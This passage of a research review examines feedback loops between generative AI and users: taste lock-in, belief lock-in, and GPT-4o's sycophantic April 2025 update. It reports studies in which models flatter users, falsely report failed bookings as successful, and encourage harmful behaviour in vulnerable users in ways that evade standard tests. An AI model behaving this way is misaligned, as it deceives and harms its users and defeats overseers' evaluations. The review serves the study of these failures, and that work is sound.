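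Users' average liking for what they see rises from 0.46 to nearly 1 because their tastes end up matching the outputs, so approval ratings would not reveal a problem. Judged by users' original tastes, the final outputs score 0.45, slightly less than at the start, while fixed tastes would have led to 0.55. This is lock-in and, by the standard of the original tastes, also a mild collusive equilibrium. But the original tastes may not be the right standard, since someone who has come to love B may see no reason to judge the outputs by their earlier, slight preference for A.

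The example also contradicts a statement in Wei and colleagues' introduction that any item with even a slight advantage in users' current preferences eventually dominates. Their theorem is much weaker than that statement. For two items like these, it guarantees dominance only when an item already makes up more than 87.5 per cent of the outputs and users' tastes are already close to that item.

The second rule is an assumption about people, and Wei and colleagues cite only indirect evidence for it. For example, they mention an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but that does not show that tastes move towards the average output, or how fast. Boredom would move tastes the other way. The model also gives all users a single set of tastes, so it leaves out changes in who the users are.

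### What reference data changes

Reference data puts every item it contains back into the training set in each round, so no item can disappear for good. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of it, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. The proof shows that two copies of the system that start differently become more alike every round. Its condition is:

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

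$L_p$ limits how much a difference between the two generators can grow in one round of choosing, and $L_w$ does the same for a difference in tastes. Both increase very fast with sharpness. At a sharpness of 1, the condition allows a synthetic share of about 0.28 per cent. At 5, the value in the main experiments, $L_p$ is about 970 million and $L_w$ about 4.9 billion. The synthetic share must then be below about one in ten billion, which rules out even one synthetic picture in a training set of 5,000.

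The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. If users picked at random, the loop would settle at the reference mix for any synthetic share below 100 per cent, but the condition would allow a share of at most one-sixth.

In the two-item example, if the reference data are half A and half B, the actual limit on the synthetic share is two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Below that limit, there is a single equilibrium. At a synthetic share of 50 per cent, the system settles at about 73 per cent of one item and 27 per cent of the other, and the starting point determines which item gets the larger share. Reference data can therefore prevent an item from disappearing without preventing lock-in.

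A result by Ferbach and colleagues gives a more practical guarantee when users choose from a short list. With $K$ candidates, choosing can multiply an output's share by at most $K$ in one round. If the synthetic share is below $1/K$, the reference data dilute the picks faster than choosing can concentrate them. For example, with four candidates and a synthetic share of 20 per cent, no output can become more than four times as common as in the reference data, provided the loop starts from the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues assumed fixed tastes, but this argument does not depend on what users like, so it also holds if their tastes drift.

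### The image experiments

Wei and colleagues tested their model on CIFAR-10, again with a formula in place of users. In each round, a pretrained generator produced 10,000 pictures. The program selected 5,000 of them according to the current tastes, mixed in any reference data, and trained the generator further on 5,000 pictures.

Without reference data (the original, evenly balanced photographs), simulated users who initially valued only airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10 per cent to above 95 per cent by round 20. Users who initially valued only cats drove the generator towards cats. When reference data made up 90 per cent of the training data, all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases. When it made up half, airplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent.

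The theorem does not cover the stable runs, because their synthetic share was 10 per cent, about a billion times what the condition allows at that sharpness. The runs are evidence that reference data can stabilise such a loop in practice, but they do not confirm the proof, and the proof gives no reason to expect that 10 per cent is safe elsewhere.

These runs are also a weak test of coevolution, because the drift rate was only 0.01 and the original tastes still had about 82 per cent of the weight after 20 rounds. The airplane lovers and the cat lovers still wanted different things, and their generators produced similar mixes mainly because nine in ten training pictures came from the same balanced set. Showing that both systems reach the same equilibrium would require running them until the tastes had converged too.

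Wei and colleagues also tested faster drift without reference data. At a rate of 0.3, users' tastes first spread out over all ten classes, which slowed the growth of airplanes, and then returned to airplanes as these became more common. Airplanes still came to dominate. Because users started out valuing only airplanes, these runs did not test whether a common item can overtake a rarer one that users slightly prefer, although the equations imply that it can.

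The share of airplanes also rose more slowly than the equations predict. Under the first rule, it should have reached 94 per cent after one round. One likely reason is that the first 10,000 pictures included only about 1,000 airplanes, too few to fill most of a selection of 5,000 unless the program picked the same pictures repeatedly.

The researchers ran each main setting only once. They repeated the airplane experiment three times with a different type of image generator, and the share of airplanes reached between 58.3 and 59.0 per cent by round 10, so chance probably had little effect there. The pictures also became blurry, so the generator was losing quality through its own errors while selection narrowed its range. With GPT-2, a small language model, the share of sports stories rose above 90 per cent in ten rounds when the simulated users favoured sports. GPT-2's results matched the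 theory less closely, and its outputs were uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference data.

### Choosing the reference data

If the reference data determine where the system ends up, whoever chooses them has a lot of power over the outcome. Suppose a company wants frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 per cent of the outputs, but good pictures of them are expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues propose a method that searches for the cheapest reference data that would guarantee those shares.

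| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Protected classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Balanced | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Designed | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The designed set met the target for about a third less than the balanced set that also met it. It works by making each protected class about 24 per cent of the reference data, which are a third of the training set. Each protected class is therefore about 8 per cent of the training set before users choose anything.

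The rest of the designed set consists of automobiles. The set contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so the generator keeps producing these only as long as users keep choosing them. The method protects only the kinds of output its designer thought to include, and a company may not know which kinds it will later regret losing.

The proof also assumes that the reference data never change. An archive from before the loop began meets this condition but gradually becomes dated. Newly collected human writing or pictures would be more current, but the generator may already have shaped the tastes of the people who made them, in which case the reference data would change as the loop runs.

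Reference data offer less protection if some of the choices are malicious. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated which pictures went into the next training set. Adding real photographs moved the outputs back towards the mix in the real data, but a limited number of them was not enough to defend against the attack.

### A precedent in biology

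Biologists have studied a similar system since 1981, when Russell Lande put Fisher's account of ornaments and the preferences for them into mathematical form. In Lande's model, which Mead and Arnold review in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (2004), females who prefer long tails tend to have sons with long tails and daughters who prefer them. When selection changes the average tail length, the average preference therefore changes by a fixed fraction $b$ of that amount. Nothing selects for the preference directly, so each preference has a tail length at which the gain in mates balances the loss in survival, and these equilibria form a line. According to *Runaway evolution from male-male competition*, tail and preference run away from the line if $b$ times the strength of sexual selection exceeds the strength of natural selection. Otherwise, the population settles at a point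 on the line that depends on where it began. If being choosy lowers females' fitness, the line can shrink to a single point, sometimes one with no exaggerated ornament. Reference data have a similar effect in Wei and colleagues' model, where they replace many possible outcomes with one. The mechanisms differ, however, since females in Lande's model inherit their preferences, while simulated users acquire theirs from what they see. Selection against choosiness also acts on the preference itself, whereas reference data act only on the generator and affect users' tastes through what it produces.

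### Several generators that feed each other

Generators also train on one another's outputs, because those outputs end up in shared datasets. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when this happens, training a model on more of its users' choices can make it serve those users worse. Users' tastes stay fixed in this analysis, so the problem comes entirely from the interaction between models.

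Researchers trained two image generators together, one for simulated users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Each generator's training data was at first half real pictures and half synthetic pictures that users had chosen. The researchers then gave the warm generator another 2,000 chosen pictures per round, raising the synthetic share of its data from 50 to 60 per cent. The extra pictures made its outputs more appealing to its own users when at most 30 per cent of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but less appealing in a setting where more did.

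Part of the explanation is that choosing the warmest pictures from a mostly cool collection still yields fairly cool pictures. But Zhang and colleagues argue that training on more of the users' choices can backfire even when the chosen data push a model in the right direction. Their worked example is flawed because repeated training would move the models away from the equilibrium they analyse, multiplying some deviations from it by about −1.6 each round.

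The same reversal can occur in a loop that settles. Suppose a caption writer and an image generator train on each other's outputs, and users want brighter pictures. The pictures they choose are one point brighter but also one point less detailed. If 60 per cent of any loss of detail comes back through the other model each round, the loss builds up to $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5 points. If each lost point of detail also makes pictures half a point darker, the total effect on brightness is $1 - 1.25$, or −0.25, so the pictures end up darker than if users had chosen nothing.

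Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models settle at a single stable point if both use enough real data and some standard mathematical conditions hold. That point can still be bad for users. In the experiment with warm and cool colours, where half of the training data were real at the start, the models settled even in the setting where the extra choices backfired. A company that checked only whether its model had stopped changing would have missed the problem.

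## Chatbots and their users' beliefs: the lock-in hypothesis

People whose tastes drift towards a generator's output may end up happy with it, but people whose beliefs drift the same way may also end up wrong. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could leave a population confident of something untrue, even if everyone is trying to get it right. Chatbots and people learn from each other, and each side treats the other as an independent source. People can therefore hear their own opinions back from a chatbot and mistake them for confirmation.

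### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose many people are estimating the height of a tower, and Ann has measured it once, at 50 metres.

1. Ann tells a chatbot that the tower is 50 metres high. The chatbot learns from its users, so its estimate moves slightly towards 50.
2. Ann asks the chatbot for its estimate. The answer already contains her measurement, but she takes it as a second opinion and becomes more confident.
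3. Ann repeats her estimate with this extra confidence, and the chatbot learns from it as though she had measured again.
4. The chatbot has also passed her measurement on to everyone else, and they report it back as part of their own beliefs.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, a belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which measures confidence. Twice as many measurements give twice the precision. To combine two beliefs, a person averages the estimates, weighted by precision, and adds the precisions, which is correct if the sources are independent. With one chatbot and $N-1$ people, the precisions in the next round are:

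$$q'_{\text{chatbot}} = p + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q_{\text{person}}, \qquad q'_{\text{person}} = p + \lambda_2\, q_{\text{chatbot}}$$

Here $p$ is the precision that comes from one's own measurements, which everyone keeps making. The trust weight $\lambda_1$ is the share of a person's stated confidence that the chatbot accepts, and $\lambda_2$ is the share of the chatbot's stated confidence that a person accepts.

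Confidence that starts with the people grows by a factor of $(N-1)\lambda_1$ on its way to the chatbot, which adds up everyone's reports, and changes by a factor of $\lambda_2$ on its way back. Each round trip therefore multiplies it by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round and soon hardly count. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of converging on the truth. If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to converge on it. (As printed, the theorem refers to each person's average of their own measurements, which always approaches the truth. The proof concerns the combined beliefs.)

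With 100 people and one chatbot, $N$ is 101, and trust weights of 0.1 give a product of exactly 1. Small changes around that value matter a lot:

| Both trust weights | Product | One unit of confidence after 20 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 45 |

At 0.09, the loop is useful because the chatbot passes on what other people have found. In the long run, this makes each person's estimate as accurate as if they had made 22 times as many measurements. At 0.11, the first 25 rounds of measurements keep about 90 per cent of the weight forever.

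But "false" here only means "not exactly right". People make 2,500 measurements over those 25 rounds, so at 0.11 the group's final error would typically be about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. The loop does more damage if early evidence is misleading and better evidence arrives later, when people are already too confident to change their minds.

### How much depends on the assumptions

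An ideal reasoner would subtract their own contribution from the chatbot's answer. Users cannot do this because they don't know what the chatbot learned from whom. They can trust it less, which corresponds to a lower $\lambda_2$, but with a million users, trust weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in.

This assumes that the chatbot treats the beliefs of a million users as a million separate pieces of evidence. If training instead gives users a fixed total weight, so that each one counts for $1/(N-1)$, the number of users cancels out and the product is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires people to trust the chatbot's stated belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows, since a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The threshold is easy to reach if each user counts separately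 and hard to reach if their total weight is fixed, but nobody has measured which case is closer to how companies train chatbots.

The basic example also has no contact between people, but the general theorem covers any network of trust. Contact can make lock-in easier because people may double-count their friends' beliefs as well. If everyone gives their friends a total weight of $f$, the condition becomes $f + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$. At trust weights of 0.09, two friends with a weight of 0.1 each are enough to cross the threshold. Friends therefore help to anchor beliefs only if people listen to them instead of the chatbot, or if the friends know things that have not been through the loop.

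Another extension allows trust to differ between people and to change slowly. Lock-in still follows if the trust weights, multiplied for each person and then added up, always stay above some number greater than 1. The proof relies on a theorem that excludes networks in which people exchange beliefs only with the chatbot, but the round-trip argument suggests that the conclusion holds for them too. The extension does not cover people who lose enough trust to break the loop. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who received feedback learned to adjust how much they relied on a model's advice, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. Such adjustment is a safeguard for questions whose answers people can check, but it may not help much in politics or ethics, where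 this feedback is rare.

Qiu and colleagues leave open how outside knowledge would affect the loop. In their model, the chatbot's own measurements are no better than one person's. Better measurements would make the locked-in belief more accurate without changing the threshold, which depends only on trust. To prevent lock-in, developers would also have to give less weight to what users say.

### A simulation with 100 agents

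Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to play 100 agents. The agents started with opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

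On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not retire. Opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The convergence held across eight runs.

The instructions made this outcome likely because they described the authority as having expertise and the agents as keen to update their beliefs, and forbade the agents to call the issue complex. No new evidence entered the discussion. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can produce agreement among agents instructed to defer, but it provides little evidence about how readily people would defer. Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people here. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*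 (2026) compared them with 391 people who read messages from the same forum, and the models poorly reproduced how those people's beliefs changed.

### What happened in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. Their version covered 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, and used language models to extract concepts such as "climate change". The main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

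The researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the ends of the branches and broader clusters above them. They then measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\,\text{average}\big(|T| / |T_{uv}|\big)}{\log |T|}$$

$|T|$ is the number of concepts in the tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both concepts of a pair. $D$ ranges from 0, when every concept is the same, to 1, when no pair has anything in common. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared cluster contains 1,000 concepts.

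This measure is very sensitive to repetition. $D$ also falls to about 0.5 if one pair in 1,000 is the same concept twice and all other pairs are unrelated. A modest number of near-identical requests could therefore look like a large loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering out repeated messages and trying other measures.

The researchers first asked whether diversity fell over the whole period. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They suggest the rise may have occurred because some users were discovering new uses for chatbots. When they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

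They then tested whether diversity started to fall faster when the website switched to a new version of a model. If diversity had been falling by one point a month and then began to fall by two, a graph would show a kink at the date of the switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden kink is some evidence that the switch was responsible. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches in the data. The results were fairly robust for one GPT-4 update and one GPT-3.5 update. For the last GPT-3.5 update, the change was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and on another, the trend turned slightly upwards.

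Finally, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after more updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

### Other explanations for the drop

Different people may have been using the website at different times. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Habits across the whole user base changed about three times as much as those of individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. They also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and a lot of automated requests. A gradual change in who uses a website would not by itself produce a sudden kink, but a new version could attract new users as soon as it appears. Following the same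 people over time rules out this explanation, but Qiu and colleagues' results were weaker when they did this.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that the uses changed too, with requests to generate text growing from 23 to 55 per cent of WildChat conversations. If a new version is better at one task, people may use it more for that task without changing their beliefs. People also settle into habits. Copilot users tried 10 to 30 per cent fewer kinds of task and topic at the end of their time in the data than at the start, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds that people's first few interactions shape how they use chatbots long afterwards. In WildChat, however, users with low or moderate activity explored more over time.

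Diversity of concepts is also a poor measure of diversity of belief. It would fall if everyone started asking about abortion, even if they disagreed about it as much as ever. It could also stay high while people came to agree on every topic they raised.

Even if the new versions did narrow people's ideas, they may not have learned that narrowness from users. A company could test this by training two versions, one with recent conversations and one without, and assigning users to them at random. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why diversity dropped, and call for randomised experiments.

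### Do people adopt a model's judgements?

Experiments can at least test the step from model to person. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more happy or more sad. Half the groups were sadder, but people classified 53 per cent as more sad, and a neural network trained on their answers classified 65 per cent that way.

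The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If a network cannot tell sad groups from happy ones and 53 per cent of the labels are "sad", it will be right most often if it always answers "sad". Glickman and Sharot's network did this when they trained it on random labels with that slight imbalance. When they used accurate labels with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 per cent.

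New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 50 per cent at baseline to 61 per cent in the last block of trials. In a parallel experiment with people in place of the network, the bias did not grow.

Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network, but in only 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. When the researchers described other people's answers as an AI's, the figure was 32 per cent, which suggests that much of their trust in the network came from the AI label. But people also learned from an accurate algorithm, which reduced their average error in a task about moving dots from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* likewise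 reports that interaction with AI can reverse stereotypes as well as amplify them.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases will compound as each new model learns from people whom earlier models influenced. Glickman and Sharot's experiment did not test this, because they never retrained the network on the later participants' answers.

Models can also shift opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which influenced both what they wrote and their answers to a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, found similar effects among 2,582 people,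 most of whom were unaware of the influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they had accepted none of its suggestions. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes did not help.

The researchers had deliberately biased these assistants. A model that isn't instructed to be biased may have little effect or the opposite one. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people who discussed health topics with an ordinary model were less likely to become surer of their existing beliefs than people who read static cards. Only a model explicitly told to manipulate made more people switch sides. It is also often unclear whether effects last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with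 1,035 participants, measured beliefs only immediately afterwards.

### Measuring both directions

Few studies examine how people and AI systems adapt to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found only 7 that did.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either read a statement on a controversial topic or debate it with a chatbot that held an opinion. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's moved substantially towards theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the person. People may have resisted because they knew they were in a debate, whereas a writing assistant influences them while they write what feels like their own argument.

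Chatbots also adapt their wording to users more than users adapt theirs to chatbots. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more likely one side is to use a word if the other has just used it. In English WildChat conversations, the increase for common nouns was 44 percentage points for the chatbot and 14 for users. Users adapted to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to each other. The chatbot also adapted more than its users in the seven other languages tested.

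In the terms of the lock-in model, the chatbot gives its partner a large trust weight and the partner gives it a small one. But this adaptation can end with the conversation. It affects other users only if the company trains on the conversation or the chatbot otherwise stores it, and neither study tested that. A chatbot that adopts each user's opinion might even preserve differences between users, but it would never correct anyone, a problem closer to flattery than to lock-in.

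### How "delve" came and went

The best evidence of chatbots' influence over several years comes from vocabulary. ChatGPT's early versions used certain words, such as "delve", unusually often, and these words became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews soon after its release in November 2022. Scientists may simply have pasted in its text, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). A later version of their study covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, up to April 2026. They estimated how common a word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

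In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 per cent more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Sports podcasts showed no rise in "delve". In an accompanying experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed the pattern.

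The influence on "delve" did not lead to lock-in. The word's use peaked around the middle of 2024, and in science and technology podcasts it then fell to 15 per cent below the estimate. By then, "delve" had become known as a sign of AI writing, and later OpenAI models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", however, stayed more common than expected. People may correct for a model's influence once they recognise it, but most participants in the experiment did not recognise it.

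Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of the models. If so, new human writing is also less reliable as reference data.

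## Flattery in chat assistants: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

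### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Developers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of fresh data and the memory feature, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations.

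Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a made-up example, the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, so training makes it more likely.

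OpenAI's accounts do not give the actual weights of the reward signals, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. The company said this data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

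### What the tests had shown

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

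The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The ratings were also the new reward signal, so training could be expected to improve them whether or not the advice got better. The testers judged the model by their own sense of how it should behave, which was closer to an external standard, but they had only their impressions to weigh against favourable metrics.

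The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users found the flattery so excessive that they considered the model unusable.

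Users complained about a problem that their ratings had not revealed. One likely reason is that each rating covers a single conversation, while praise that is pleasant at first may become irritating with repetition. Users could also compare the assistant's answers online, and praise is less convincing when others have received it too.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions early.

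### Whether this was a collusive equilibrium

The update only partly meets the definition of a collusive equilibrium. Both sides scored acceptably in the A/B test, but many users objected after the full release. Quality probably fell by an external standard, since OpenAI judged that the update broke its published rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy. The company did not publish any measurement of how much the advice had worsened.

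The update lasted only a few days, which is too short to show stability. There is also no evidence that users' preferences had begun to adapt to it, so it may not have been coevolution. A policy exploiting an imperfect reward is enough to explain the flattery.

A later episode is a better candidate for a lasting effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred the model's conversational style. It had already withdrawn the April 2025 update, so these users were defending a different version of GPT-4o.

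Their loyalty is also weak evidence of a taste for flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. They complained that its replacement was less creative and less reliable, as well as less pleasant. The protest shows a mild kind of lock-in, in which a company can find it hard to withdraw a model once people have formed habits around it, whatever those habits are.

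### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done, counting only answers that clearly approved or clearly did not. On average, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. In conflicts from a Reddit forum where the community had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time. The measure leaves out most answers to general requests for advice, because a typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 cases.

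They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. As the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explains, one version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table compares people's answers after talking to the approving version with answers after talking to the disapproving one:

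| What people rated | Difference with the approving version |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model | 8–9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

These figures show that the two versions had different effects, but not which version changed people's minds. The disapproving version may have led some people to apologise unnecessarily. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. Nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, either. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people in total, dealt with this by using imaginary conflicts in which the Reddit community had blamed the person asking. The effects on judgement were larger in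 these experiments, although participants had less at stake.

In one of those experiments, some people were told that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them.

### Whether people's preferences changed

Most of this evidence suggests that flattery satisfies tastes that people already have. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the flattering model. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were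 no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The model could not have created this preference in a few minutes, though some of it may have come from chatbots that participants already used.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who were assigned a model had 12 conversations with it about personal problems, and the model kept no memory of earlier ones. People usually said they would rather ask friends or family for advice than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering model than with the neutral one. People in the flattering group were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

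Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the flattery probably caused these differences. But the difference in whom people would ask appeared early and then persisted, which would also happen if people liked the flattering model better from the start. The weekly question was about the chatbot each person had been using, so the answers could reflect either a new taste for flattery or just a good opinion of that chatbot.

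*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) shows how easily people's tastes can seem to change. Over three weeks, people with a flattering model turned to it increasingly often for subjective personal questions. That increase was statistically significant and the increase among people with a balanced model was not, but the two trends did not differ significantly from each other. People's choices also depended on what they were asked. When asked for their immediate preference, they favoured a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not clearly more than half the time. A company that collects only immediate reactions may therefore miss preferences that its users already have.

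### Training on simulated thumbs

Nobody has published an experiment that repeatedly retrains a harmful model on real people's approval, and such an experiment would raise ethical objections. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated the users with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it towards the behaviour these users rated best and away from the behaviour they rated worst.

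Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted encouragement to give in to an addiction, the model learned to provide it. In another setting, the model's booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings if they were told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that 98 per cent of the simulated users rewarded sound advice and 2 per cent rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The descriptions of the 2 per cent suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It could also do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished those users.

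Such targeting is hard to detect. Even if every conversation with the vulnerable 2 per cent went wrong, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including no such conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy are even less likely to detect it, because their questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. In the version with 2 per cent vulnerable users, the trained model scored no differently on those tests from the original model. Memory gives a chatbot many more cues about its user, and OpenAI reported that it sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

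The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's test scores. Another remedy used a separate model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned instead to talk users out of booking.

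Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real people do so. It does show that a model may learn such behaviour even if only a small number of users reward it. The simulated users also never changed their standards, so the experiment covers only how a model learns from its users.

### Ratings and harm in real conversations

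The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, which could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

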